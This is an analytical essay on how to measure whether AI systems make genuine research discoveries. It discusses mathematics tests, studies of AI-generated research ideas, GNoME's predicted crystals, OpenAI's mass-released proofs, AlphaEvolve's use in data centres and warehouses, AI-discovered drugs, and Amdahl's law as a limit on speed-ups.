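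The original authors had already worked on the questions, so they were better placed than a workshop reviewer to notice a weak experiment or an unjustified conclusion, though they may have been biased towards their own approach. The study covered only two cases, and companies have since improved on the models it used, so it can't show what agents are unable to do. It does show that an agent can complete every practical step of a project without producing research that experts accept. The number of steps a system completes by itself is therefore a poor measure of whether it could replace the researchers.

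### What these tests leave open

The organisers of these tests favour problems whose answers they can check. Epoch AI can only use conjectures that can be stated with the definitions available in Lean. Its test also gives no credit for showing that a conjecture depends on a more famous open problem, though mathematicians might value that more than anything else one could prove about it. First Proof accepts ordinary written proofs, but only short ones. Neither test covers building a theory over several years.

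Published work can also contain hints to an answer that is still private. Richard Schwartz, a mathematician at Brown University, gave First Proof a variation on a question about paper Möbius bands that he had recently settled. A Möbius band is a strip given a half-twist and joined at the ends. He thought a good graduate student could solve the variation fairly quickly with his earlier paper, but that someone without it might need years.

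Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting his published proof. Abouzaid and colleagues report that some passages followed it line by line and reused its labels without citing it. The systems could download papers during the test, so they may have found the proof then or learned it in training. They still had to adapt it to a different kind of map, which is real mathematical work. But a system that can adapt an existing proof might fail where no similar proof exists.

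*From Solvers to Research* describes a way to remove such hints, proposed by the mathematician Peter Sarnak. His "AlphaZero Test" is named after a program that learned chess and Go from the rules alone. A theorem prover would have to settle the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without any outside data or theory. Pierre Deligne proved the conjecture in the 1970s using geometry that other mathematicians had spent decades developing. The test would separate invention from borrowing very clearly, but human mathematicians don't have to start from so little, so failing it wouldn't show that a system is worse than a person at research.

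The largest gap in these tests is that people supply every question. Epoch AI notes that its test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. It cites the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, finding the right statement is often much harder than proving it. Abouzaid and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that they had no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

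### Letting the system choose the question

A stronger test would require a system to choose a question that experts later judge worth asking. One version could work like this:

1. The organisers give the system a broad field, the literature up to a certain date and a fixed budget. They decide beforehand how many questions it may submit, for example 20.
2. Specialists who are not involved in building the system get the same instructions and also submit 20 questions.
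3. The system and the specialists try to answer their own questions, and hand in their failures along with their successes.
4. Someone rewrites all 40 in the same style, so that the judges can't recognise the AI's prose.
5. Other experts search for earlier work, then rate how much each question matters and what the attempt to answer it taught them.

The fixed number prevents a company from generating 10,000 questions and announcing only the best one. The specialists' questions provide a baseline for comparison, since many questions that human researchers ask also turn out not to matter.

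The judges should see the attempted answers because a question can seem better than it is. Si, Hashimoto and Yang had found that a language model's ideas outscored human experts' on novelty. In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), they randomly assigned ideas from both sources to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out. When reviewers rated the finished projects, the scores for the AI's ideas fell much further than those for the human ideas, and the AI's earlier advantage disappeared.

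Even experienced judges may undervalue a question that doesn't fit current thinking, as most of Mendel's few readers did. So the organisers could check again after several years whether researchers outside the test had chosen to work on any of the questions.

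## Whether a new result is useful

Novelty and usefulness are separate properties, so it can take years to judge whether a question was worth asking. Tossing a coin 200 times will almost certainly produce a sequence of heads and tails that nobody has seen before, but the sequence is useless. Dexamethasone, by contrast, was useful without being new. Doctors had prescribed this cheap steroid for about 60 years when a large British trial showed in 2020 that it cut deaths among COVID-19 patients on ventilators by about a third.

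A result can be useful in three ways. It may work in practice, as a drug or an algorithm does. It may help other researchers solve further problems, even if nobody outside research ever needs it. Or it may help people understand why something is so. A result can have one of these uses without the others. Aspirin relieved pain for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane worked out in 1971 how it does so.

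### Ideas that looked better before anyone tried them

In the 2024 study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 49 researchers wrote project ideas in language processing, and 79 researchers reviewed them alongside a language model's ideas. On a scale from 1 to 10, the reviewers gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The model had an advantage in quantity because, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed the duplicates and ranked the rest, while each person submitted one idea.

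In the follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 24 researchers each carried out one of the model's ideas, and 19 each carried out a human's idea. The table shows how much the average scores changed between the proposals and the finished projects, using figures from *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*.

| | Change for the model's ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
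| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. On effectiveness, the model's ideas fell from 6.00 to 4.13, while the human ideas barely changed, from 4.83 to 4.78. The difference between the final scores was not statistically significant, so the study shows that expert reviewers had overrated the model's ideas, but not that those ideas were worse than the human ones.

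This is probably because reviewers had to guess whether a proposal would work, and they guessed optimistically about the model's proposals. Once somebody had run the experiments, reviewers had less to guess about. The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, since trying an idea can't make it less new. Perhaps reviewers recognised earlier work more easily when they had a full paper to read.

The study covered one field, a model from 2024, and ideas that had not been tested before they were proposed, with about 100 hours of work on each. An agent that can run a small experiment first could discard some of the bad ideas, but someone would have to repeat the study with such an agent to find out how much this helps.

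### GNoME's crystals

Materials science has the same problem on a much larger scale. In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures. GNoME generated candidates, partly by swapping elements in known crystals, and a neural network estimated the energy of each one. The developers ran quantum-mechanical calculations on the most promising candidates and used the results to train the network for the next round.

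A crystal counts as stable here if no combination of other known compounds with the same elements has lower energy. The 2.2 million structures passed this test against the compounds known beforehand. About 381,000 still passed when the new structures were also compared with one another.

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, went through samples of the shorter list and published a critique in 2024. They found little evidence of compounds that were novel, credible and useful at once:

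- **Novelty:** many entries were slight variations on known compounds, with one element replaced by a similar one.
- **Credibility:** many structures gave similar metals separate, fixed positions, the same fault that critics found in the A-Lab's predicted targets.
- **Utility:** thousands of entries contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, which makes a practical use unlikely.

Cheetham and Seshadri also objected to the word "materials". In their view, a compound becomes a material when it has been shown to do something, and GNoME had produced a list of proposed compounds.

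Google DeepMind stood by its paper and replied that scientists elsewhere had already made hundreds of the predicted structures (736, according to the paper). This is good evidence that those predictions are credible, but chemists made all 736 without GNoME's help.

Researchers have made some use of the list. The A-Lab used GNoME's stability data when choosing its targets, and the Materials Project, a public database, has added some of the structures, which other groups can search or use to train their own models. No widely reported device or process yet depends on a crystal that GNoME proposed first.

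Some later systems start from the intended use instead. Microsoft's MatterGen, published in 2025, generates crystals to match a requested property. Its developers asked for a certain stiffness, had one of the proposed compounds made, and measured a stiffness fairly close to the target, about 15% below it. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then pointed out that the compound had been in the literature since 1972 and was in MatterGen's training data.

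### A proof that taught mathematicians little

Mathematicians wanted a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem largely for what it would teach them. Buckmaster told NPR (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026) that understanding the equations more deeply would probably provide "a new toolkit" for complicated flows, which could lead to better models of turbulence and aircraft lift.

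OpenAI's agents supplied a 166-page paper. The mathematicians NPR contacted in September believed the proof was correct, mainly because its Lean version had passed the computer's checks. But James Maynard said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much", because it doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. He thought it could still advance the field after serious rewriting.

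Readers may not even be studying the argument that the computer checked. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, compared the paper with the Lean code and found places where the code proves a weaker statement than the paper makes. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, but not the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. So the theorem is probably correct, but someone who spends months on the paper could still reach a step that nobody has verified.

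### What became of the 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's October release raised these difficulties hundreds of times. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed a full solution in 63% of the release's 372 groups of results and a solution to special cases in another 27%.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites the repository's own figure that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third, which fits the 127 formal proofs reported at the release. The two figures may be based on different counts. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

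Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts, besides the three it withdrew, to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Shurui Liu, the Stanford mathematician who wrote *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, checked 11 of the manuscripts with an agent he had helped develop. It found mistakes in all 11 that OpenAI's internal model had missed. Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that he expected most of the proofs to be correct or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

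Nobody has published a count of the results that people understand. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), the most systematic attempt at a guide, covers 38 of the 372 groups. Xie had an AI system read each argument and pick out methods that might be reusable, then checked some of the statements. Several methods looked new, but Xie found no new theory on the scale of the great frameworks of twentieth-century mathematics.

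Specialists who read the manuscripts had mixed experiences. In an essay translated in Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse*, the mathematician Melissa Lee wrote that a senior colleague could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems and would have thrown it away if he had received it as a journal editor. According to news.at's *Mathematik und KI*, Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, found outstanding ideas in some of the papers but said that they were badly written and failed to credit earlier work properly.

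The clearest example of a new result that has been built upon is about the Riemann zeta function. The zeros that matter for the primes lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1. Under the Riemann hypothesis, they all lie on the line down the middle, at 1/2. Before October, nobody could rule out zeros in any fixed-width part of the strip. OpenAI's manuscript showed that there are none to the right of 7/8 and, by symmetry, none to the left of 1/8. The result has a Lean proof, which someone outside OpenAI has also checked.

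Several papers used it within weeks:

- *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) moved the boundary from 0.875 to about 0.87496, with help from OpenAI's Codex.
- *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) moved it to about 0.87489.
- *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) extended the method to related functions over other number systems.
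- *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) used the result to limit a number that is zero or less exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true.

Other researchers understood enough of the argument to take it apart and adjust it. The numerical gains were tiny, though, and they did not last. If Alpöge's November proof of the Riemann hypothesis is right, as the Lean checks indicate, the boundary for the zeta function is 1/2. The constant in the last paper must then be exactly zero, because Brad Rodgers and Terence Tao had already shown that it can't be negative. The October work would then be useful only for what its method can do on other problems.

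Xie gives another example of reuse. One manuscript proves a limit on what three-layer circuits can compute efficiently. Xie says one of its lemmas leads to a similar limit for circuits with any fixed number of layers.

Practical uses are harder to find. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the results. Matrix multiplication, which takes up much of the world's computing, shows why. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n³ steps. One manuscript, which has a Lean proof, claims that little more than n^2.25 steps are enough for very large tables. But as Xie notes, its argument gives no algorithm and shows only that a fast method must exist.

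### Whether an answer that nobody understands is a discovery

Some people hold that a correct answer is a discovery even if nobody understands the proof. OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry, removed technical complications from the research of Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report, quotes him as saying that he doesn't know whether anyone understands the proof even now. He takes a risk by relying on it, because it has no Lean version and nobody had finished checking it.

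Mathematicians used results they didn't fully understand long before AI. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, and its proof runs to tens of thousands of pages. No one person had fully understood the proof, according to Quanta Magazine, yet other mathematicians have relied on the result for decades. The start-up Axiom Math recently formalised the proof and reported 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 of the published papers.

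An answer without an explanation can also settle many other results at once. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* mentions hundreds of papers and books on what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true. A proof removes that condition from their theorems, whether or not anyone can understand it. Some people also simply want to know the answer. Vedomosti's *FT* (2026) reports that the British mathematician Marcus du Sautoy said AI had helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years, and that without AI he would probably have died not knowing the answer.

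Others think that understanding is the point of research. Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London who supervises Kim's work, told the Financial Times that the role of mathematics was always to build and understand structures, not just to prove results. Liu ranks the people who explain an AI-assisted proof above those who obtained it, and well above those who built the AI. The classification of finite simple groups is a weaker precedent than it looks, because specialists understood its separate parts and could answer questions about them.

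Merely knowing that a result is true is least useful when everybody already believed it. In October, OpenAI said that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the five physicists who vetted the proof accepted it but said of the 1,147-page written version that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. Edward Witten, who helped to formulate the problem, called the proof a very important milestone but doubted that it would change how physicists work, since they already trusted the theory.

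Aaronson gives a practical reason for mathematicians to understand new results. He has no doubt that if they absorbed the ideas in all 372 groups of results, they would do new things with them, some of practical value. The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture fits this view. Nine mathematicians wrote an explanation of it, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that it soon inspired further work. But Aaronson also acknowledges that mathematicians would not need to understand the results for this purpose if AI systems did the understanding and applying as well.

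The definition used here doesn't require anyone to understand a discovery, so an unreadable proof can be one. People can still disagree about what research is for and about what leads to further progress. Later events could settle the second disagreement but not the first.

The people who are content with answers would have a stronger case if researchers kept citing theorems like the one Kim uses without following the proofs, and still got results that held up. Their case would be even stronger if an AI system turned the matrix multiplication theorem into a faster program. The other side would have a stronger case if new work built on the results that somebody had explained while the rest went unused, or if a readable account of the Navier–Stokes proof led to better models of turbulence.

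Comparing explained and unexplained results would need some care, because people tend to explain the results they already expect to be fruitful. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to pay for workshops to help people understand the major results. If the organisers chose the topics at random from a list of comparable results, they could check a few years later whether the explained ones had been more fruitful than the others.

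## What commercial adoption shows

Commercial adoption is attractive evidence because people who pay for a result, or depend on it, lose money if it fails. This gives them a reason to check it that readers of a press release don't have. While mathematicians can argue for years about whether a theorem was worth proving, a company that adopts a new routing method for its warehouse will soon notice if its trucks drive further.

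However, people use "adoption" for three different things:

- Buying an AI tool. Laboratories can now choose between several products for researchers, and Scripps News lists Anthropic's Claude Science, OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, Microsoft's Quine and Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist.
- Using the tool's output in production, as when a company runs its computers on a scheduling rule that an AI system wrote.
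- Selling a product whose key finding came from AI, such as a drug.

Only the last two bear on whether AI produces useful discoveries. A laboratory may buy a tool to summarise papers, or because its rivals have one, and keep paying for it for years even if it leads to no discoveries. Use can also spread much faster than benefits. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, but that this has raised programmers' output by only 3.6%.

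Even the last two kinds don't show that AI worked alone. A scheduling rule saves the same amount of electricity whoever thought of it.

### AlphaEvolve in Google's data centres

The best-documented case of production use is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It builds on the system that found a new bin-packing rule in 2023, and it also improves programs by repeatedly rewriting and scoring them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides the evaluator, the code that scores each new version.

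One early use was itself a kind of bin packing. Google has to assign computing jobs to machines, and a machine that runs out of memory may still have idle processors that no job can use. For each machine that could take a job, AlphaEvolve's rule calculates *c*, the share of the free processor capacity that the job would need, and *m*, the share of the free memory. It then gives the machine a score:

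−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Higher scores are better. The sum of the two ratios is smallest when *c* and *m* are equal, so the rule favours machines where the job would use the same share of both free resources. If a job needs 10% of the free processors and 10% of the free memory on one machine, the score is −2.2. If it needs 10% of the free processors and 40% of the free memory on another, the score is −4.75, so the rule ranks the first machine higher.

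According to the white paper *AlphaEvolve*, the rule evolved from the one Google was already using. Engineers tested it in a simulator and on recent workloads not used in the search, then introduced it throughout Google's data centres. Later measurements showed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

AlphaEvolve also worked on a kernel, a small program that carries out a basic operation on a chip. Google uses this kernel to multiply large tables of numbers when it trains its Gemini models, and AlphaEvolve looked for better ways to divide the tables into pieces. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the kernel became 23% faster and that Gemini's training time fell by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of the training time.

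These figures come from Google, which has a product to promote. But Google also pays for its own computers, and it had used the scheduling rule for more than a year before announcing it. It would have had little reason to keep a rule that wasted capacity.

The white paper makes it possible to see who set each objective and who checked the result:

| Task | Objective that people set | How people checked the result |
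|---|---|---|
| Scheduling jobs | Leave less capacity stranded | Simulator, unseen workloads, then measurements in the data centres |
| Gemini kernel | Run faster on Google's chips | Tests on table sizes kept out of the search |
| Chip circuit | Use less area and power | Formal checks, and review by chip designers |
| Attention code, a central part of language models | Run faster | Comparison with the original on random inputs, then review by experts |

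People set all four objectives, and so decided what was worth improving. They also designed or carried out all the checks. AlphaEvolve supplied the new idea, and because nobody specified the steps, it did more than a tool in the strict sense would.

Production use can also make AI's contribution look larger than it was, as the chip circuit shows. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from the circuit, and Google put the change into an upcoming chip. But other design software, which engineers use later in the process, independently found the same improvement. The change was correct and useful, but the chip would probably have had it anyway.

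### Later users

Meta has a similar system for its advertising models. *KernelEvolve* (2025), by a team at the company, describes an agent that writes versions of a kernel for several kinds of chip from its specification. The team reports that some ran up to 17 times as fast as the equivalents in PyTorch, a general-purpose software library. Google's smaller gain of 23% was over a kernel that experts had tuned, which is a much harder standard.

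Meta's main problem was that its engineers, who knew how to write kernels, did not have time to write them all. An expert needs two to eight weeks to optimise one kernel for one type of chip, the company needs thousands of them, and a single missing kernel can stop a whole model from running on a new chip. AI accelerates this work enough to let the company do things it would otherwise have put off.

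OpenAI has made a comparable claim about its own systems. In a passage METR quotes, it said GPT-5.6 Sol had launched and monitored a training process that made text generation more than 15% more efficient.

Google put AlphaEvolve on general sale in July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) collected endorsements from 16 organisations, which had adopted it to very different degrees. The chipmaker Infineon and the supply-chain company Kinaxis described only early trials, with Infineon praising its "initial experiments" and Kinaxis reporting gains on benchmark datasets. JetBrains, which makes software for programmers, said that its engineers "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision".

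FM Logistic went further. It runs a warehouse in Poland with more than 17,700 storage locations, where workers on electric trucks collect cartons. Klimowicz and Nawalgaria (2026), in *How FM Logistic tackled the traveling salesman problem at warehouse scale*, describe the work:

1. The company gave AlphaEvolve its existing algorithm, which planned routes one step at a time.
2. It wrote an evaluator that used data from 60 real tours and measured the average distance travelled per item.
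3. It added penalties for unworkable plans, such as overloading a truck, assigning the same box twice or taking too long to calculate.
4. AlphaEvolve generated hundreds of candidate programs per experiment. The winner builds each tour around a dense cluster of items and runs a precise distance calculation only on the most promising orders.

The new algorithm was 10.4% more efficient than FM Logistic's previous one and now runs in production. The company expects it to save over 15,000 kilometres of travel a year. This is good evidence that the result is useful, but weaker evidence of a discovery, because FM Logistic did not compare the algorithm with the best published methods. Grouping nearby stops is also a standard idea in route planning.

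Choosing the objective can also be the hardest part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, found that experts worked hard over many months to find the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions. A customer who reports only the final improvement omits this work.

### Drugs that began with AI

Drugs are the most demanding example of the third kind of adoption. A company must spend years and a great deal of money before it can sell one, and regulators require evidence from patients. Phase 1 trials mainly test whether a drug is safe. Phase 2 trials look for the right dose and the first signs of benefit. Phase 3 trials test the drug on hundreds or thousands of patients. The candidates from Robin and Co-Scientist had been tested only on cells when the systems' developers published them, so they had not begun these trials.

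Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has got much further. In this disease, scar tissue builds up in the lungs and makes breathing harder. The drug's developer, Insilico Medicine, also makes the AI software used to find it. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that AI found both the molecule and its target, an enzyme called TNIK. The drug is therefore a better test of AI's ideas about biology than a new molecule for a known target would be.

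Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) published the phase 2a results in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. According to BiopharmaTrend, 71 patients at 22 sites in China took either a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The amount of air patients could force out after a deep breath rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group taking the highest single dose, 60 mg once a day, and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group.

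The difference is encouraging but uncertain, since each group had only about 18 patients. Side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo, though Drug Discovery and Development reports that liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common treatment-related reasons for stopping. AJMC reports that the quality-of-life data were "largely inconclusive" and that the researchers want longer trials with more varied patients.

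AI contributed at the beginning, but people still had to make the compound, test it in the laboratory and run the trials. In *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico's scientists say that their software has cut the average time from starting a project to choosing a molecule for clinical development to 13 months, compared with an industry average of two and a half to four years. The software does not shorten the time that patients in a trial have to take the drug.

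One drug can't show whether AI improves a drug's odds of success in trials. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) counted results up to the end of 2023 and found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs (about 88%) had succeeded in phase 1 and 4 of 10 (40%) in phase 2. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry body, put the average success rates for all drugs from 2011 to 2020 at 52% in phase 1 and 29% in phase 2.

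The phase 1 result suggests that AI may help chemists design safer molecules, although companies that chose well-understood targets would also have had fewer unexpected safety problems. Phase 2 matters more for discovery because it is usually the first real test of whether a drug acts on the disease. Four successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 74%, so AI-discovered drugs may do no better than others at this stage.

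In June 2025, Insilico's scientists wrote that no drug from AI-powered discovery had yet made it through clinical testing. Drug Discovery News reported that the company had not yet begun its phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Phase 3 trials for this disease usually treat patients for about a year, and recruitment and regulatory review add more time, so approval by late 2026 was very unlikely.

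Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib, which succeeded in phase 3 trials in 2025, could be the first AI-discovered drug approved under a looser definition of the term. Chemists at Nimbus Therapeutics designed it using Schrödinger's simulation software, so some people call it AI-discovered. But scientists already knew its target, and a rival's drug for the same target had been on sale since 2022. Approval would show that software can help design a good molecule, but not that AI had found a new way to treat psoriasis.

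### When money moves before the evidence

Investors also risk money on AI discoveries, but often long before anyone can use the result. Shares of gene-editing companies fell shortly after Anthropic announced its enzyme system in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that his team suspected the system "could represent a new gene editing mechanism", but nobody had shown that it edited genes or had any other function.

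The fall in share prices reflects what investors thought might happen, including what they thought other investors would do. A trader who expects others to sell can make money by selling first, even if the science comes to nothing. Prices fell before anyone had turned an "interesting pattern" into "useful knowledge", which is where most of the work lies, according to Gustavo Sudre of King's College London, quoted in an article on the Scripps News site.

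Software developers have widely adopted AI tools, and the results are easier to count. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, then compared how their output changed. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised.

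| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases, the versions developers packaged for others to use, rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues then looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. More new apps appeared, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. A larger share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience.

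Their explanation is that people still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means more of one is a poor replacement for the other. At this elasticity, if both matter equally at some stage of the work, doubling the AI's output while human effort stays the same raises the final output by only 21%. Even unlimited AI output would raise it by only 26%.

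The data don't show whether the new apps were poor or whether users hadn't found them yet. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, where Google and Meta report their gains. But adoption measured by subscriptions or lines of code would have suggested a far larger benefit than users received.

Low adoption can be misleading too. In 1888, the Austrian botanist Friedrich Reinitzer discovered liquid crystals when he found that a compound related to cholesterol seemed to have two melting points, with a cloudy liquid in between. The American company RCA presented the first liquid crystal displays in 1968, so for 80 years anyone judging the discovery by its commercial adoption would have thought it close to worthless.

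Price can also limit the adoption of a useful result. Drug Discovery News reports that the two established drugs for pulmonary fibrosis are about to become cheaper as their patents expire. That would make them hard to displace, so rentosertib could sell badly even if it works.

### Paying for discoveries instead of tools

A subscription costs the same whether or not the customer discovers anything. An AI company's income would be much better evidence of what its systems can do if customers paid only for successful discoveries.

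Some AI drug companies already have contracts of this kind. In January 2024, Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, agreed to look for drugs with Eli Lilly and Novartis. The two firms together paid $82.5 million upfront and promised up to about $2.9 billion more if the work reached certain milestones, plus royalties on sales. Takeda bought zasocitinib from Nimbus on similar terms, paying $4 billion upfront and promising another $2 billion if annual sales became large enough.

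Companies that sell general-purpose language models still mainly charge for access. But in January 2026, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote that as AI moved into areas such as drug discovery, she expected licensing and outcome-based pricing to give the company a share of the value created.

An invented example shows why an AI company's choice of contract would be informative. A pharmaceutical firm offers the company either $10 million now or 5% of the sales of any drug that results. Both expect a drug that reaches the market to sell $2 billion over its lifetime, which would make the royalty worth $100 million. About 8% of drugs that enter clinical trials win approval, according to the Biotechnology Innovation Organization. At those odds the royalty is worth about $8 million on average, so the AI company should take the cash. If it takes the royalty instead, it probably believes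 its drug has a better than 10% chance of approval, and it will lose money if it is wrong.

The headline figures for such deals are less informative. The initial payment to Isomorphic was less than 3% of the possible total, and the rest depends on successes that may never come. Biotechnology firms also signed contracts with milestones and royalties long before they used AI, so the form of the contract doesn't show whether people or software had the idea. Isomorphic employs chemists and biologists, and it would collect the same royalty whether they or the software made the decisive step.

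## Whether discovery as a whole speeds up and still needs researchers

A field's total output does not show who made its discoveries. Suppose two fields each go from 100 results a year to 200 after adopting AI. In the first, every researcher uses AI and works twice as fast. In the second, the researchers work as before while AI systems produce another 100 results without them. If all the researchers left, output would fall to zero in the first field and to 100 in the second.

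Replacement can also happen without any speed-up, as when a laboratory swaps its scientists for cheaper software that produces just as much. The number of discoveries can rise because a field gets more money or people. A faster rate of discovery may suggest that progress would be slower without the AI, but it doesn't show whether the experts are still needed.

### Why the human share limits the speed-up

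The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a calculation helps only as much as the remaining parts allow. The same reasoning applies to a research project:

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the project's original time that AI takes over, s is how many times faster AI does that work, and S is the speed-up of the whole project.

Suppose a project used to take researchers ten months, and AI now does 80% of it (p = 0.8) 20 times faster (s = 20).

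1. People still do the other 20%, which takes two months.
2. AI does eight months' worth of work in 8/20 of a month, or 0.4 months.
3. The project now takes 2.4 months, so it is about 4.2 times faster.

If a project takes ten months and people must do a fifth of the work, even infinitely fast AI could only cut the total to two months, a fivefold speed-up. Running several projects at once doesn't raise this limit, because a researcher still needs two months for each.

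| Share AI takes over (p) | Speed-up if AI is 20 times faster | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.2 | 5 |
| 95% | 10.3 | 20 |
| 99% | 16.8 | 100 |
| 100% | 20 | No limit |

Replacement means that p reaches 1. At 0.99, a project can still need an expert, because p measures time, not importance. The last 1% of a ten-month project is about three days. If an expert would notice in those three days that the main result is wrong, the project fails without the expert, however fast the rest went.

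In laboratory sciences, some of the time AI can't shorten involves no work by researchers. For example, Robin's claimed 200-fold time saving leaves out the wait for cells to grow. In these sciences, AI would replace researchers if it took over all their work, even if the waiting remained.

An early case in physics shows how small the overall gain can be. According to Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?*, Mario Krenn and his fellow doctoral students in Vienna spent months in 2014 trying to design an experiment to observe a particular quantum state. Krenn then wrote a program called Melvin, which proposed a design overnight. It took four more years to make the experiment work. If the students would otherwise have needed another six months to find a design, Melvin cut the project from four and a half years to four, a speed-up of about 1.1 times. Robert Fickler,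 who worked on the experiment, thought the group could have come up with the design too, but said that they hadn't.

AI companies run into the same limit. As Claude writes more of Anthropic's code, human review has become the constraint, which the company calls a textbook case of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

### What the public records show

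In its August 2026 survey, METR collected public records of discoveries, whether or not AI had contributed, and looked for a change of pace around January 2026. It found that people were reporting software vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use) much faster than before, that mathematics had probably sped up somewhat, and that records for efficient algorithms showed no clear change.

| What METR counted | Earlier rate | 2026 |
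|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in cURL, a program that transfers data | 9 in 2025 | 36 by late June |
| Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic | 6 in 2025 | 39 by early August |
| Vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser | 210 in 2025 | 342 by early August |
| Vulnerabilities that Microsoft disclosed | 1,243 in 2025 | 1,927 by mid-August |
| New papers in combinatorics | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
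| Solutions to Ben Green's 100 open problems | Just under 2 a year | 3, one of them partial |
| Strength of Stockfish, a chess program | About 50 rating points a year | No clear change |

AI found at least 18 of the 39 OpenSSL vulnerabilities, but only 1.3% of Microsoft's entries mention AI. Either people left AI's help out of most of Microsoft's records, or other changes account for much of the increase in recorded vulnerabilities. METR suggests that organisations may be spending far more on finding them. Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million in free use of its Mythos Preview model for this work.

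Many of the flaws AI finds are minor. In cURL, 12 of the 15 AI-marked reports had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. But the increase also includes serious flaws. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a dramatic rise in vulnerabilities rated high or critical starting around late March, when Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview.

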